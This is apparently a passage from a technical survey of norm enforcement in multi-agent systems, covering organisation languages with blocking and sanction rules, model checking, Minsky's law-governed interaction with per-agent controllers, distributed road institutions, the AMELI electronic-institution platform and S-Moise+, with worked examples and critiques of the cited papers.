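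Aştefănoaei and colleagues propose alternating between counts-as rules and sanctioning rules until neither adds anything. The consequences of the driver's overdraft then follow at once, but there is a new way for the process to run forever, since each sanction may lead to another violation. Their revised rule still checks for forbidden situations before it adds sanctions, so it does not prevent the standstill. Moving the check to the end would prevent it, but the organisation would then permit an offence only if the offender could afford the fine, which few rule-writers would want.

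Sanctioning can also run as a separate process, just as a speeding fine arrives some time after the camera takes the picture. If the counts-as rules run separately too, a shopper can take a product without paying and return it before the organisation applies them. To guarantee that violations still have consequences, the designer then has to assume fairness, meaning that a rule that remains applicable is eventually applied. In all these versions, the check for blocking stays with the action, because an action can't be blocked once it has taken effect.

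### Verifying an organisation

Mistakes like the one in the second-offence rule are easy to overlook, and members of the group developed several ways to check programs before anyone uses them.

Dastani and colleagues use a variant of propositional dynamic logic, in which [α]φ means that φ holds after every possible execution of action α. If φ is a contradiction, α has no possible execution. In their version of the railway, boarding without a ticket is always forbidden, and they prove that a passenger who starts outside without a ticket cannot enter and then embark:

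1. Entering puts the passenger on the platform and does not change the fact that it has no ticket.
2. Embarking from there would put it in the train, still without a ticket.
3. The counts-as rule turns this situation into `viol⊥`.
4. An axiom of the logic makes `viol⊥` a contradiction, so the sequence has no possible execution.

The proof is sound, but another axiom of the logic, which the proof does not use, leads to a contradiction. Under this axiom, an agent can perform an action whenever the action's precondition holds. The precondition of embarking is being on the platform and not in the train; having a ticket is not part of it. Embarking is therefore both possible and impossible for a passenger on the platform without a ticket. It follows that nobody can be in that position. By the same reasoning, the example's initial state is contradictory, so anything can be proved from it. Restricting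 the axiom to actions that the organisation would not block removes the contradiction.

Dastani and colleagues describe their approach as limited to closed systems. To verify a program, they combine it with the sequence of actions that each agent will perform and consider every order in which these actions can interleave. Nobody has these sequences for an open system, but some properties can be verified without them. For example, no state that the organisation admits contains `viol⊥`, whatever the agents do. Whether every passenger eventually reaches the train, however, depends on what the passengers do.

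Aştefănoaei and colleagues translate the transition rule into Maude, a language for describing systems by rules that rewrite one state into another, and use its model checker to search all possible runs of a program. In their example, a passenger has a fixed plan to enter and then embark without a ticket. The model checker finds a run in which the passenger embarks without a ticket when the blocking rule is off, and finds no such run when it is on.

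In that case the passenger has no other action left after the refusal, so the system stops and no one travels without a ticket. The railway that stopped because of the second-offence rule would pass this kind of test too. To find the fault, a designer would also have to check whether passengers with tickets can still board.

The choice of formula matters for fines too. Aştefănoaei and colleagues find that a passenger on the platform without a ticket eventually pays. But they test the formula only from the initial state, where the passenger is not on the platform, so it would be true even if the program had no fines. The formula needs "always" in front so that the model checker also tests it from later states. The program passes that stricter test because the fine appears in the same step as the violation.

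Dennis and colleagues also check the agents' own programs. They built ORWELL into a framework for model checking agents written in different languages. Their example is a version of the dining philosophers, a standard problem about shared resources. Five agents sit around a table with five chopsticks, and each needs two to eat. If every agent picks up the left chopstick and waits for the right one, nobody ever eats.

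To avoid this, a norm tells odd-numbered agents to pick up the right stick first and even-numbered agents the left. An agent that has food and holds only the wrong stick violates the norm and loses its food. An agent that has no food and has put down both sticks gets food as a reward. The reward does not depend on why the agent has no food, so an agent that has just lost its food as a punishment can get it back by putting its stick down. The penalty is therefore mild, but it gives the agent a reason to release the stick, which the others need.

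Dennis and colleagues also let actions return information, which the 2009 definitions do not provide for. For example, an agent that reaches for a stick learns whether it got the stick.

Dennis and colleagues used "white box" agents, whose internal state the model checker can see, and found an error in the organisation's code that had not shown up otherwise. This is consistent with regulating agents from outside, because the white box agents are prototypes that the designers wrote themselves. Dennis and colleagues accept that little is known about the agents in a deployed system. They suggest that designers could publish a prototype that provably obeys the norms, as a guide for outside developers.

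### 2OPL and rules that change

The language's successor is 2OPL, short for Organization Oriented Programming Language. Its SourceForge download page (*2OPL*, 2010) lists the same components: brute facts, effect rules, norms and sanction rules. The interpreter builds on the logic programming language Prolog and supports three ways of specifying norms. The combined system of Dybalova and colleagues uses 2OPL for its organisation and includes the deadlines that Tinnemeier and colleagues had left for later.

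In the 2009 definitions, the rules stay the same while the program runs. *Programming Norm Change* (2010), by Tinnemeier, Dastani and Meyer, lets programmers write rules that modify norms at run time. These rules can change either the general norms or the obligations and prohibitions that those norms have already created for individual agents.

The older language shows why changing rules at run time takes more than editing the list. Suppose the railway has so far only fined passengers without tickets, and its operator now adds a blocking rule with the condition F(in_train(i) ∧ −ticket(i)). The organisation evaluates conditions from Ω₀, so the new rule also covers earlier rides. If the history contains a single ride without a ticket, the condition is true from now on, and the organisation refuses every action by every agent. Buying a ticket does not help, because the old ride stays in the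 history.

The operator could avoid this by recording a brute fact when the new rule comes into force and restricting the condition to later states. Passengers already on the train without a ticket at that moment would still trigger the rule, so the rule also needs `done(i, embark)`.

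## Placing an intermediary beside each agent

A single program judges every action in the Utrecht organisation, so if it fails, nobody can act. Law-governed interaction, the earlier system of Minsky and Ungureanu, gives each agent its own intermediary, a program called a controller. Everything the agent sends, and everything other members send to it, goes through its controller first. All controllers in a group apply the same rules, but each decides on its own.

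The design had to meet four requirements. Enforcement had to work without a central program, and something had to compel the members to follow the rules. The rules had to be written in an explicit text that one general mechanism could apply, rather than in the agents' code. A group also had to be able to adopt rules without burdening agents outside it, because nobody can get everyone in a large system to change at once.

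Minsky and Ungureanu implemented the design in a toolkit named Moses. Minsky later separated the abstract model from Moses in *Decentralized Regulation of Distributed Systems* (2007), so that engineers could also implement the model for other kinds of communication, such as wireless networks.

### The law and the controllers

A group is a tuple ⟨L, A, CS, M⟩ with four parts:

- L is the law, the set of rules that binds every member.
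- A is the set of agents in the group.
- CS contains one control state for each agent.
- M is the set of messages that members can exchange under the law.

The control state of an agent is a small collection of facts, such as `budget(5)` or `role(regulator)`. The agent's controller maintains these facts, and the agent has no direct access to them. The control state serves the same purpose as the trace in the Utrecht language, but it is much smaller because the controller stores only the facts needed to apply the law, such as a balance, rather than everything the agent has done.

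The law responds to events. When agent *x* sends message *m* to agent *y*, the event `sent(x, m, y)` occurs at *x*'s controller. When the message reaches *y*'s controller, the event `arrived(x, m, y)` occurs there. The law's answer to an event is a ruling, which is a list of operations for the controller to carry out. Minsky (2014), in *Dependable Management of Untrusted Distributed Systems*, defines the law as a function

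L : E × S → O*

where E is the set of events, S the set of possible control states and O* the set of finite lists of operations. Some operations add, remove or change facts in the control state. `forward` sends a message on to the receiver's controller, and `deliver` hands it to the receiver itself. If the list is empty, nothing happens, and this is how a law blocks a message.

A message from *x* to *y* goes through these steps:

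1. Agent *x* hands the message to its controller, which causes the `sent` event.
2. The controller works out the ruling from the event and *x*'s control state. The ruling may change the control state and forward the message.
3. The controller attaches a hash of its law, which is a short string that a one-way function computes from the law's text. Two different laws almost never have the same hash. The controller of *y* accepts the message only if the hash matches that of its own law.
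4. The `arrived` event occurs. The controller of *y* works out a ruling from *y*'s control state, and this ruling may deliver the message.

A ruling can also tell the controller to forward a different message from the one the agent sent, or to name a different sender. The controller finishes one ruling before it starts the next for the same agent, so the agent cannot spend its last unit of budget twice by sending two messages at almost the same moment. Laws in Moses are programs in a restricted version of Prolog. No automatic check can guarantee that such a program stops, so Minsky and Ungureanu rely on the law's author to make sure it does.

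To join a group, an agent first obtains a generic controller, either from a server that lists them or on its own machine. The controller has no law yet. The agent then applies to the group's secretary, a program that holds the law and the list of members. The secretary sends the controller the law and an initial control state, and afterwards takes no part in exchanging messages.

### A budget for database queries

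The main example is the shared database with a budget of queries for each member. One agent, the regulator, hands out budget, and clients may pass some of theirs on. The law has five rules:

| Event | Condition | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| An agent sends `giveBudget(v)` | The sender has the role of regulator | Forward the message |
| An agent sends `moveBudget(v)` | *v* is at least 0 and at most the sender's balance | Subtract *v* from the sender's balance and forward `giveBudget(v)` |
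| `giveBudget(v)` arrives | The receiver has a balance, which may be 0 | Add *v* to the balance and deliver the message |
| An agent sends a query | The sender's balance is above 0 | Subtract 1 from the balance and forward the query |
| A query arrives | None | Deliver the query |

Suppose that client *x* starts with nothing, receives 5 units from the regulator, passes 2 on to client *y* and then sends four queries:

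| Event at *x*'s controller | Balance before | Ruling | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| `giveBudget(5)` arrives | 0 | Add 5, deliver | 5 |
| *x* sends `moveBudget(2)` to *y* | 5 | Subtract 2, forward `giveBudget(2)` | 3 |
| *x* sends its first query | 3 | Subtract 1, forward | 2 |
| *x* sends its second query | 2 | Subtract 1, forward | 1 |
| *x* sends its third query | 1 | Subtract 1, forward | 0 |
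| *x* sends its fourth query | 0 | Empty | 0 |

This law drops the fourth query without notifying *x*, so *x* may find it hard to tell a refusal from a slow database. The law's author could easily add a rule that sends *x* a notice.

Client *x* cannot create budget by sending `giveBudget(100)`, because only a regulator may send that message. It has to send `moveBudget`, which its controller turns into `giveBudget` only after subtracting the amount from *x*'s balance. Budget given by the regulator does not come out of any balance. The regulator therefore controls the total load on the database, while the clients decide among themselves who uses it.

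### Returning unused budget

So far the law only reacts to messages. If *x* receives a budget of 5 units and then has no queries to make, the units go unused while other clients may need them. Minsky and Ungureanu therefore add a rule that a client must return its budget if it makes no query for ten seconds.

The timers used for this are called enforced obligations. The operation `imposeObligation` starts a timer at the agent's controller, and `repealObligation` cancels all timers of the same type. If a timer runs out, the event `obligationDue` occurs, and the law determines the response, as it does for any other event. In the extended law, a ten-second timer starts whenever budget arrives. A query cancels the pending timers and starts a new one. If a timer runs out and the balance is not zero, the controller sets the balance to zero and sends the units to the regulator.

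Suppose *x* receives its 5 units at second 0 and passes 2 on at second 3. The transfer does not change the deadline, which is still second 10. A query at second 6 moves the deadline to second 16, and another at second 12 moves it to second 22. If *x* makes no third query by then, the controller sends *x*'s last unit back.

The controller does this whether or not *x* cooperates. Blocking alone could not achieve it, because blocking only stops messages that agents choose to send. Minsky and Ungureanu contrast the controller's action with obligations in deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, which describe what an agent must do but do not make it happen.

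The rule still has a gap. Two clients can keep 5 units forever without making a query if one passes them to the other at second 9, gets them back at second 18, and so on. Each transfer starts a new timer for the receiver, and by the time the sender's old timer runs out, the sender's balance is empty. Both controllers apply the law correctly, but neither has a record of how long the units were idle before they arrived. The law's author could close the gap by making each transfer include the time left on the sender's timer. The sender's controller has this information because it records every pending obligation in the control state, with its starting time and duration.

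Another rule handles lost messages. The sender's controller subtracts the units before forwarding them, so they would vanish if the receiver's controller had failed. In that case, an `exception` event occurs at the sender's controller, and the rule restores the balance and informs the sender.

### One law for everyone, applied locally

A law of this kind applies to every member, but each controller evaluates it locally. A ruling depends only on the event and the control state of the agent where the event occurs, and it can order operations only at that agent. When a thousandth client joins the database group, it brings its own controller, and the other controllers have no extra work unless the new client sends messages to their agents.

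The limit on the total number of queries applies to the whole group, but no controller computes the total. The limit holds because each controller stops its own agent when it has no queries left, and every transfer subtracts as many queries from one agent as it adds to another. Whoever writes a law must find a way to split a group-wide rule into local rules like these.

The split can waste units. If the regulator divides 1,000 units equally among 100 clients, a busy client runs out after ten queries, even if most of the others have made none. A central counter could admit the first 1,000 queries, whoever sent them. Transfers and the ten-second rule reduce the waste, but they make the law more complicated.

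Some rules cannot be divided among the intermediaries. For example, selling a book to the highest bidder requires somebody to compare all the bids. For such cases, Minsky and Ungureanu add a coordinator to the group as an ordinary member, and the law reroutes the relevant messages to it. The coordinator keeps the information a central mechanism would have kept and makes the same decisions. They correctly conclude that their system can enforce every policy that a central one can, but a group that sends all its messages through the coordinator has a central bottleneck again.

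Even then the controllers offer some protection, because they can limit how often each member writes to the coordinator. Minsky's *Bracing Heterogeneous Distributed Systems via Built-in Frameworks* gives a law that does this for a server. The server tells a client the minimum delay between messages. The client's controller stores this delay and the time of the client's last message, and forwards the next message only if more than the minimum delay has passed since then. A central coordinator cannot protect itself this way because it has to receive a message before it can reject it.

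Wang and Minsky (2014), in *Fault Tolerance in Heterogeneous Distributed Systems*, use a coordinator for only a small part of a group's activity. In their example, three police commanders want to exchange teams. If each just sent their role to a colleague, one commander might accept a new team and refuse to give up the old one. The commanders therefore enter a special state, which their controllers record, where they cannot give orders and can send roles only to each other. A trusted supervisor lets them out once no commander has two roles and no two commanders have the same one. Ordinary orders to the teams never go through the supervisor.

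### What mediation costs

With controllers, one message becomes three, and two controllers have to evaluate the law. Minsky and Ungureanu calculate the additional time as

overhead = t(*x*, Cx) + e(sent) + t(Cx, Cy) + e(arrived) + t(Cy, *y*) − t(*x*, *y*)

Here t(*a*, *b*) is the time a message takes from *a* to *b*, Cx and Cy are the controllers of *x* and *y*, and e is the time a controller needs to evaluate and carry out the ruling for an event. The relative overhead is the overhead divided by t(*x*, *y*), the time an unregulated message takes, so a value of 1 means that regulation doubles the time.

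For a central coordinator C, the relative overhead is

[t(*x*, C) + e(C) + t(C, *y*) − t(*x*, *y*)] / t(*x*, *y*)

Minsky and Ungureanu then assume typical values. A message takes 0.1 milliseconds between programs on the same machine, 5 within a local network and 100 across a wide-area network. A controller needs 1 millisecond for each event, and a central coordinator 2 for each message. If each controller runs on its agent's machine, the overhead is 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.2 milliseconds, which is about 0.02 of 100 milliseconds and about 0.4 of 5. Their results are:

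| Arrangement | Wide-area network | Local network |
|---|---|---|
| Central coordinator | about 1 | 1.4 |
| Controllers on the agents' own machines | about 0.02 | 0.4 |
| The same, with direct delivery to the receiver | about 0.01 | 0.2 |
| One remote controller that both agents share | about 1 | not given |
| Two remote controllers | about 2 | not given |

The number of extra trips across the network explains most of the differences in the wide-area column. A central coordinator adds one trip, two remote controllers add two, and controllers on the agents' own machines add none. Agents that mainly talk to each other can share a remote controller, which gives an overhead of about 1 within such a cluster and 2 between clusters. (Minsky and Ungureanu print these two values the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

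The sender's controller can deliver a message directly if the law requires nothing on arrival except delivery, as with queries to the database server. This saves one message and one evaluation.

None of the values in the table is a measurement. The 1 millisecond per event is Minsky and Ungureanu's forecast, which assumes better Java compilers and a simpler language for laws. Their version of Moses at the time took about 3.5 milliseconds. With that value, the relative overhead of controllers on the agents' machines is 0.07 across a wide-area network, but it rises to 1.44 within a local network, slightly above the 1.4 for a central coordinator. A fair comparison would slow the coordinator down as well. If it still needed twice as long as a controller, its overhead in a local network would be 2.4. The controllers' advantage in a local network therefore depends on how fast the coordinator is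 assumed to be, and Minsky and Ungureanu report no measurement of its speed.

They do report the speed of a single controller in detail. They gave it 3,000 query events in each run and varied the number of clients from one to ten. It processed between 290 and 390 events a second and was fastest with five clients, because it can work on events from different clients in parallel. They say their tests over networks generally agreed with the formulas at 3.5 milliseconds per event, but communication times varied too much to summarise neatly.

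Later papers give much lower figures. Minsky puts the overhead at 30 to 100 microseconds for most of the laws he studied. Wang and Minsky give about 50 microseconds and date the measurement to around 2000, which is hard to reconcile with the 3.5 milliseconds that Minsky and Ungureanu reported in 2000. The difference hardly matters across a wide-area network. Two remote controllers would have a relative overhead of 2 even if evaluation took no time.

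Giving each agent its own controller increases the number of messages a group can exchange. A central coordinator that needs 2 milliseconds for each message becomes congested above 500 messages a second. A controller that needs 1 millisecond for each event can process 1,000 events a second, and each message causes two events. A group of *n* members with *n* controllers can therefore exchange up to 500*n* messages a second, or 10,000 for a group of 20.

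This calculation assumes that all members send and receive equally many messages, but in the database group all the queries go to the database. If there is only one database server, its controller reaches its limit at 1,000 queries a second, however many clients there are. Direct delivery solves the problem because the server's controller then has nothing to do. In general, a very active agent slows down itself and the agents it deals with, whereas under a central coordinator it slows down every agent.

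### What members have to trust

According to Minsky, a member can be sure that the agent it is dealing with follows the law if three conditions hold: correctly implemented controllers mediate the exchange, both controllers apply the same law, and the messages between them travel securely. He considers the first condition the hardest to satisfy.

The hash shows that two controllers apply the same law only if both are genuine. Anyone who knows the text of the law can compute its hash, so a fake controller could attach the right hash to any message. In the database group, it could send `giveBudget(1000)` to a client. The client's controller would add the 1,000 units, because the rule for arriving budget relies on the sender's controller to have checked where the budget came from.

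Systems need little protection against accidental violations. If a client loses count and sends one query too many, any working controller will block the extra query, even one on the client's own machine. Minsky and Ungureanu compare the trust this requires to the trust people place in their browser or e-mail program.

A malicious member might alter a controller that runs on its own machine. To guard against this, the group needs certified machines as well as certified controllers and signed messages, and Minsky and Ungureanu advise against running controllers on the members' own machines. Moving the controllers to other machines raises the relative overhead across a wide-area network from about 0.02 to as much as 2, not counting any time for signatures. Only groups whose members are not trying to cheat can therefore get the very low overhead. With remote controllers, the system can be slower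 than an uncongested central coordinator, though it still has more capacity.

Minsky and Ungureanu reported that Moses had secure communication between controllers. Minsky later wrote that the then-current implementation used neither signatures nor encryption, which he called rather expensive, and that the project still had to add them.

Wang and Minsky argue that distribution limits the damage from an attack. A controller does not keep the messages it passes on, so an attacker who breaks into one cannot read past exchanges. The attacker would also have to break into many controllers to see the whole system. This is a good argument about secrecy, but it does not extend to the budget, because a single corrupted controller can create any number of units for the whole group.

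Somebody also has to run the controllers. Wang and Minsky expect a company to do this for its own systems, and commercial providers to do it for others at a fee. In the book marketplace, the operator would probably run them. The traders would then still depend on the operator, even though the computation is spread over many controllers.

### Voluntary membership and the locked resource

Nobody has to join a group. The law applies only to messages that members exchange as members, and an agent remains free to communicate in other ways. But if the database accepts queries only under the budget law, anyone who wants to use it has to join and accept a budget. Minsky makes the same point about whole systems, whose managers cannot force a component to adopt a law but can bar it from communicating with components that have adopted one.

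This pressure is only as strong as the restriction on access to the resource. If the database also accepts ordinary queries by another route, agents can bypass the budget. In the book marketplace, the operator can require every payment on the site to pass through a controller, but it has nothing to withhold from two traders who settle by e-mail and bank transfer.

Whether the law works also depends on what it is meant to protect. A client with budget left could send a query for a friend outside the group and e-mail them the answer. The query still uses one unit of the budget, so the limit on the database's load holds. If the law were meant to keep the data among the members, it would fail, because the leak happens outside the group.

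Members need to know about only the parts of the law that affect them. A client that didn't know about budgets, for example, would send queries and get no answers. Members' programs also have to use the Moses interface. Minsky and Ungureanu were working on a version in which the operating system intercepts ordinary messages, so that a group could include commercial software without adapting it.

### Controllers as a source of information

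Controllers can also help managers to supervise a system whose components they do not trust. Minsky describes a supermarket chain in which each branch has a program that orders goods. Such a program might order more than its branch's budget allows, so the law makes its controller count the purchase orders as they go out and report the number to any manager who asks. Managers then do not have to rely on the program's own account of what it has ordered. A manager can also remove a component from the system by having its controller block all its messages.

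An intermediary can monitor anything defined in terms of messages. For example, a printer's controller can measure how long the printer takes to confirm a job. It cannot find out how much toner is left, so the managers still depend on the printer's report for that.

The chain's laws form a hierarchy. The law at the top applies to the entire system and, among other things, requires every component to identify itself. Below it are separate laws for the managers and for the components they manage, and individual components can have laws of their own. Each law must conform to the one above it. Two components under different laws can still exchange messages, because each component's controller applies that component's law to the message.

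### Intermediaries for places instead of agents

A controller acts on messages, so it cannot enforce rules about behaviour that involves none. Testerink gives the example of a car speeding on an empty road. The car is not interacting with anyone, so a controller beside it would have no message to stop. His design for "smart roads", which have sensors and electronic signs, instead gives each stretch of road its own organisation, which receives the data from the sensors there.

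A rule can refer to facts that another organisation holds. Suppose a car passes the last sensor of segment A at 108 kilometres an hour, where the sign shows a limit of 80. It has until the next sensor to slow down, but that sensor belongs to segment B. The rule in A's program therefore labels the relevant facts, and the software obtains them from B. If the car is still above 80 when it reaches B, A's organisation adds a fine of 100 to a fine database, which is itself another organisation.

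As printed, the rule is stricter between two sensors on the same segment. If a car passes the middle sensor of segment A at 108 where the limit is 80, the organisation of A already has a speed above 80 on record, so the driver incurs the fine immediately. At the border the rule works as intended, because B has no speed on record for the car until it reaches B's first sensor.

This flexibility requires more communication than a local law does. An organisation has to query its neighbours while it checks a rule. In Testerink's formal definition, it also broadcasts the consequences of each violation to all the other organisations, and each one picks out the changes that concern it. The language has no blocking, which Testerink says would greatly complicate distributed organisations. One difficulty is that, to block an action under a rule that covers several places, an organisation would have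 to delay the action until the others had answered, which it could not do with a car that is already moving.

*Decentralized Runtime Norm Enforcement* (Testerink, 2017) compares several ways of dividing up the work of enforcing norms. Law-governed interaction attaches an intermediary to each agent, as does the electronic-institution platform AMELI, which calls its intermediaries governors. Other designs attach the rules to activities, such as a single auction, or to places and objects. Testerink proposes a network of local institutions that share observations and can ask one another to impose sanctions.

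In his main example, only cars with a permit may use a priority lane when traffic is dense. The institution for a stretch of road can observe the traffic density and the cars in the lane, but not which cars have permits. A second institution keeps the register of permits, and a third issues the fines. To detect a violation, the road's institution asks the permit institution whether the car has a permit, then reports the result to the one that issues fines.

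A central organisation could apply this rule more simply, but it would have to collect all the data in one place. Testerink points out that security requirements may forbid this, for example where the data show people's movements. The organisation may therefore have to be distributed even if one computer could handle the whole system.

Testerink correctly writes that controllers in law-governed interaction do not communicate with each other to find out whether someone is about to break the law, which is why they scale so well. He adds that a change in one agent's control state cannot affect another's. This seems too strong, since every transfer of budget lowers one balance and raises another, but such an effect can only reach another agent through a message that the law forwards. The car's controller could not look up the permit when it needed to, so the law would have to have placed that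 fact in the car's control state beforehand.

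## Regulating conversations and roles through institutional middleware

An electronic institution is an organisation in which agents can act only by sending messages, and each activity has a script that determines who may send which message at which point. Law-governed interaction adds a coordinator to a group only for rules that the group's controllers cannot apply separately, whereas an electronic institution has a similar component for every group activity.

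A designer draws the scripts in the graphical editor ISLANDER, which saves them as a file. The platform AMELI reads the file and runs the institution. AMELI is middleware, software that sits between the agents and the network that carries their messages. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues stress in *AMELI* (2004) that a new institution needs only a new file, not a new program. Developers can write the agents in any language, as long as the agents can open a communication channel to AMELI.

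### Scenes and the routes between them

Esteva and colleagues call each activity a scene and describe it as a graph whose nodes are the states of a conversation. Each arrow between two states is labelled with either a message pattern, such as "a buyer demands some number of units at some price", or a timeout. When an agent sends a message that matches the pattern on an arrow leaving the current state, the scene moves along that arrow. If a timeout expires first, the scene moves on without a message, so a silent agent need not hold up the others.

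AMELI records the values in each accepted message, and constraints on an arrow can refer to those values. For example, a designer can specify that buyers may accept only the lowest offer of a round. If the sellers have offered at 17 and 19 euros, an acceptance at 19 fits the pattern but violates the constraint.

The designer also sets the minimum and maximum number of agents for each role, and the states in which agents with that role may enter or leave.

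A second graph, the performative structure, connects the scenes and determines which roles may move from one to another. Esteva and colleagues illustrate it with a double auction, a market in which buyers and sellers both name prices. Besides an entrance and an exit, the auction has a single meeting room and any number of trade rooms. In the meeting room, traders tell a trade manager what they want to buy or sell. When enough of them are interested in the same commodity, the manager opens a trade room for it, and each trader becomes a buyer or a seller on entering. Many trade rooms can run at once.

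Agents move between scenes through connecting points called transitions. Some transitions let an agent choose where to go next, and others make agents wait for one another.

AMELI divides the work of running all this among four kinds of component:

- The institution manager admits agents to the institution and creates new scenes.
- Each transition has a transition manager, which checks the agents' requests to move on.
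- Each running scene has a scene manager, which keeps track of its state and checks messages against the script.
- Each participating agent has a governor, and an external agent can communicate only with its own governor.

### Two bids in the trade room

In the run that Esteva and colleagues show, two buyers and two sellers meet in a trade room. One buyer, BIGWire, tries to demand 0 units at 18 euros, and AMELI rejects the demand. Suppose that BIGWire then asks for 10 units at the same price. The two demands go through the same checks:

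| Check | Component | 0 units at 18 euros | 10 units at 18 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a proper request to send a message? | BIGWire's governor | Yes | Yes |
| Does the message fit an arrow leaving the current state? | Scene manager | Yes | Yes |
| Does it satisfy the constraints on that arrow? | Scene manager | No | Yes |
| Outcome | | The scene stays as it was | The scene moves to its next state |

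BIGWire's governor replies "agree" to the first demand because the request is in the correct form. After the scene manager rejects the demand, the governor sends "failure" with the reason. BIGWire can therefore correct its mistake, unlike the client in the database example, whose fourth query simply disappeared.

When the second demand arrives, the scene manager adds the quantity and price to its record and sends the message to the receiver's governor, which delivers it. BIGWire's governor then reports success.

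Delivering one message by this route takes four messages, compared with three when each agent has a controller, but the scene manager can apply rules that compare several agents' bids. Separate trade rooms have separate scene managers, which the operator can spread over several machines. Esteva and colleagues conclude that AMELI is scalable, but they report no timings, and a very busy auction would still depend on one scene manager.

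The later paper *Dispatching Agents in Electronic Institutions* (Ceballos, Noriega and Cantu, 2010) describes a different division of the checking, in which each governor keeps a copy of the institution's state and passes on only the messages that comply with the rules. This saves the scene manager from handling messages that break the rules, but the scene manager is probably still needed. If two buyers accept the last lot at almost the same moment, both governors' copies may show the lot as available, and some component has to decide which acceptance came first.

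### Obligations created by earlier messages

Messages can also create obligations that continue after a scene has ended. In ISLANDER, a designer writes these as norms of the form

done(s₁, γ₁) ∧ … ∧ done(sₘ, γₘ) ∧ e₁ ∧ … ∧ eₖ ∧ ¬done(sₘ₊₁, γₘ₊₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬done(sₘ₊ₙ, γₘ₊ₙ) → obligations

Here done(*s*, γ) means that somebody has sent a message matching pattern γ in scene *s*, and each *e* is a condition on the values in the messages. Under a simple norm of this kind, a buyer who has accepted an offer but not yet paid must pay.

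The governor turns each norm into two rules. If BIGWire accepts an offer of 10 units at 17 euros each, the first rule obliges it to pay 170 euros and creates a second rule that contains this amount and the seller's name. When BIGWire sends the payment message, the second rule cancels the obligation and the governor deletes that rule.

The governor applies these rules only to messages that its own agent sends or receives. A buyer's payment to the trade manager may be meant to oblige the seller to deliver, but the seller's governor has no record of that payment, so the designer has to make the trade manager notify the seller.

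The norms also refer to a scene in general, not to a particular run of it. If BIGWire buys 10 units at 17 euros from the same seller in each of two trade rooms, a single payment message matches both obligations. Including an invoice number in the messages would prevent this.

The obligations have no deadline. AMELI stores each one as an agent, a message the agent must send, and the scene where it must send it. If BIGWire never pays, the obligation stays pending and never becomes a violation. Esteva and colleagues also don't list unpaid debts among the reasons to stop an agent from leaving the institution.

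A designer can do better by adding payment to the trade room's script and letting buyers leave only after they have paid. BIGWire then has no permitted way to leave without paying, but it can still stay in the room and do nothing. Dastani, Grossi and colleagues claim that agents in ISLANDER and AMELI can never violate a norm, which is therefore correct for the scripts but too strong for obligations.

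### Scripts that agents cannot break

Within a scene, AMELI guarantees that the conversation follows its script, regardless of how the agents work internally. Noriega (2006), in *Fencing the Open Fields*, writes that such strict enforcement makes infractions impossible and leaves external agents no autonomy inside the institution. In discussing a fish auction, however, he writes that a buyer's agent can still choose among the permitted messages and decide their contents, including its bids, and he considers this quite enough for an auction.

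A strict script also blocks useful messages that its designer did not foresee. If the trade room has no message for reporting damaged goods, an honest buyer cannot report them there until somebody changes the specification.

Agents can also stall a scene by staying away. A scene cannot start until it has the minimum number of agents in each role, and later it may need an agent that is busy elsewhere. A timeout can move a conversation past a silent agent, but it cannot replace a missing one. Ceballos and colleagues point out that the toolset containing ISLANDER and AMELI could not force an agent to act, move it to another scene or shut it down.

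Ceballos and colleagues encountered this problem in the academic evaluation of university staff, where an agent of the institution must follow each person's file through several steps. They add a dispatcher, an agent that keeps a list of the agents present and the roles each can play. When a scene lacks an agent, the dispatcher invites suitable ones and selects the best of those that accept. It can start new agents if there are too few, up to a fixed limit for each type.

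They also state when new agents can fill the gap. The number of missing agents must not exceed the number of free places, which they calculate from two kinds of agent:

free places = (limit for temporary agents − temporary agents in this scene) + (limit for permanent agents − permanent agents in the institution)

Suppose that only temporary auditors can play the missing role and that the limit is three. All three are already in the institution, one of them in the scene that needs help. The dispatcher cannot start another, but the formula still gives two free places because it includes the places that the other two auditors will free when they finish their work and leave. If one of those two has stalled, it keeps its place and the institution cannot remove it, so the dispatcher is a better remedy for absent agents than for stalled ones.

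### Connecting messages to the outside world

AMELI regulates only messages, so a payment message changes a bank balance only if something outside the conversation carries out the payment. Noriega calls this connection between messages and the outside world grounding, and distinguishes a legal and a technical side. On the legal side, a contract or a law has to make the results binding, and on the technical side, the terms used in the messages have to correspond to real goods, accounts and people.

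His main example of an open market is MASFIT, a project to connect the fish markets of three Catalan ports. Buyers in the auction halls bid as before, while distant buyers can use software agents to bid in several markets at once. A governor belonging to the market controls everything such an agent sends and receives.

The markets and the buyers sign contracts that make a winning bid binding. The market has to pay the seller for every lot sold, even if the buyer defaults. Each buyer therefore sets up a credit line or similar security in advance, which the market can draw on to collect a debt. AMELI's list of pending obligations does not give the market a way to do this.

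When Noriega wrote, the system was working and users were testing it, but its commercial launch still depended on a satisfactory business model. He also noted a potential conflict of interest, since the firm that enforced the rules could also supply buyers with bidding agents. A competing maker of bidding agents would have to trust that firm's governors.

In another project, still in progress at the time, Noriega and a colleague connected institutions to the information systems of companies such as hotels. When a staff member sends an approved message, a server agent translates it into an operation on the company's system, such as updating the reservations database. The company's rules then apply to real records, but only for operations that go through the institution.

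Noriega also counts Compranet, the Mexican federal government's procurement system, as an electronic institution, although it does not need any software agents. The law requires federal agencies to use it for their purchases. After Compranet came into operation, officials rewrote the procurement regulations to describe how the software works. Its procedures leave more room for interpretation than an auction script, so the government relies on published information, audits and penalties to make buyers and suppliers follow the rules.

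According to Ceballos and colleagues, by 2010 developers had also used the electronic-institution tools for supply chains, hospital management and simulations of life at archaeological sites. This list shows a wide range of uses, but not how well the institutions worked with agents written by strangers.

### Roles, groups and missions in S-Moise+

S-Moise+ regulates who holds which role and who takes on which task, and has no scripts for conversations. It runs organisations that a designer has described in the modelling language Moise+. Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2006), in *S-Moise+*, use a football team as their example. Its description has three parts:

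- The structural part defines groups and roles. The defence, for instance, needs exactly one goalkeeper and three backs, and may also have a leader.
- The functional part divides a shared goal into smaller goals and combines these into missions. In a "side attack", mission m1 includes getting the ball, m2 includes taking it to the opponents' back line, and m3 includes shooting.
- The deontic part connects roles with missions. A back may take on m1, a midfielder must take on m2, and an attacker must take on m3.

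Each agent has an interface called the OrgBox, through which it sends requests to a central agent called the OrgManager. The OrgManager keeps the current state of the organisation and refuses any request that would break the rules.

When an agent asks for a role in a group, the OrgManager checks four conditions:

1. The group has such a role.
2. The group still has room for another agent in it.
3. The role is compatible with the agent's other roles in the group.
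4. The role is compatible with the agent's roles in other groups.

As printed, the second condition requires the number of agents already in the role to be less than or equal to the maximum. With a maximum of one goalkeeper, this would let in a second, so the number has to be strictly below the maximum.

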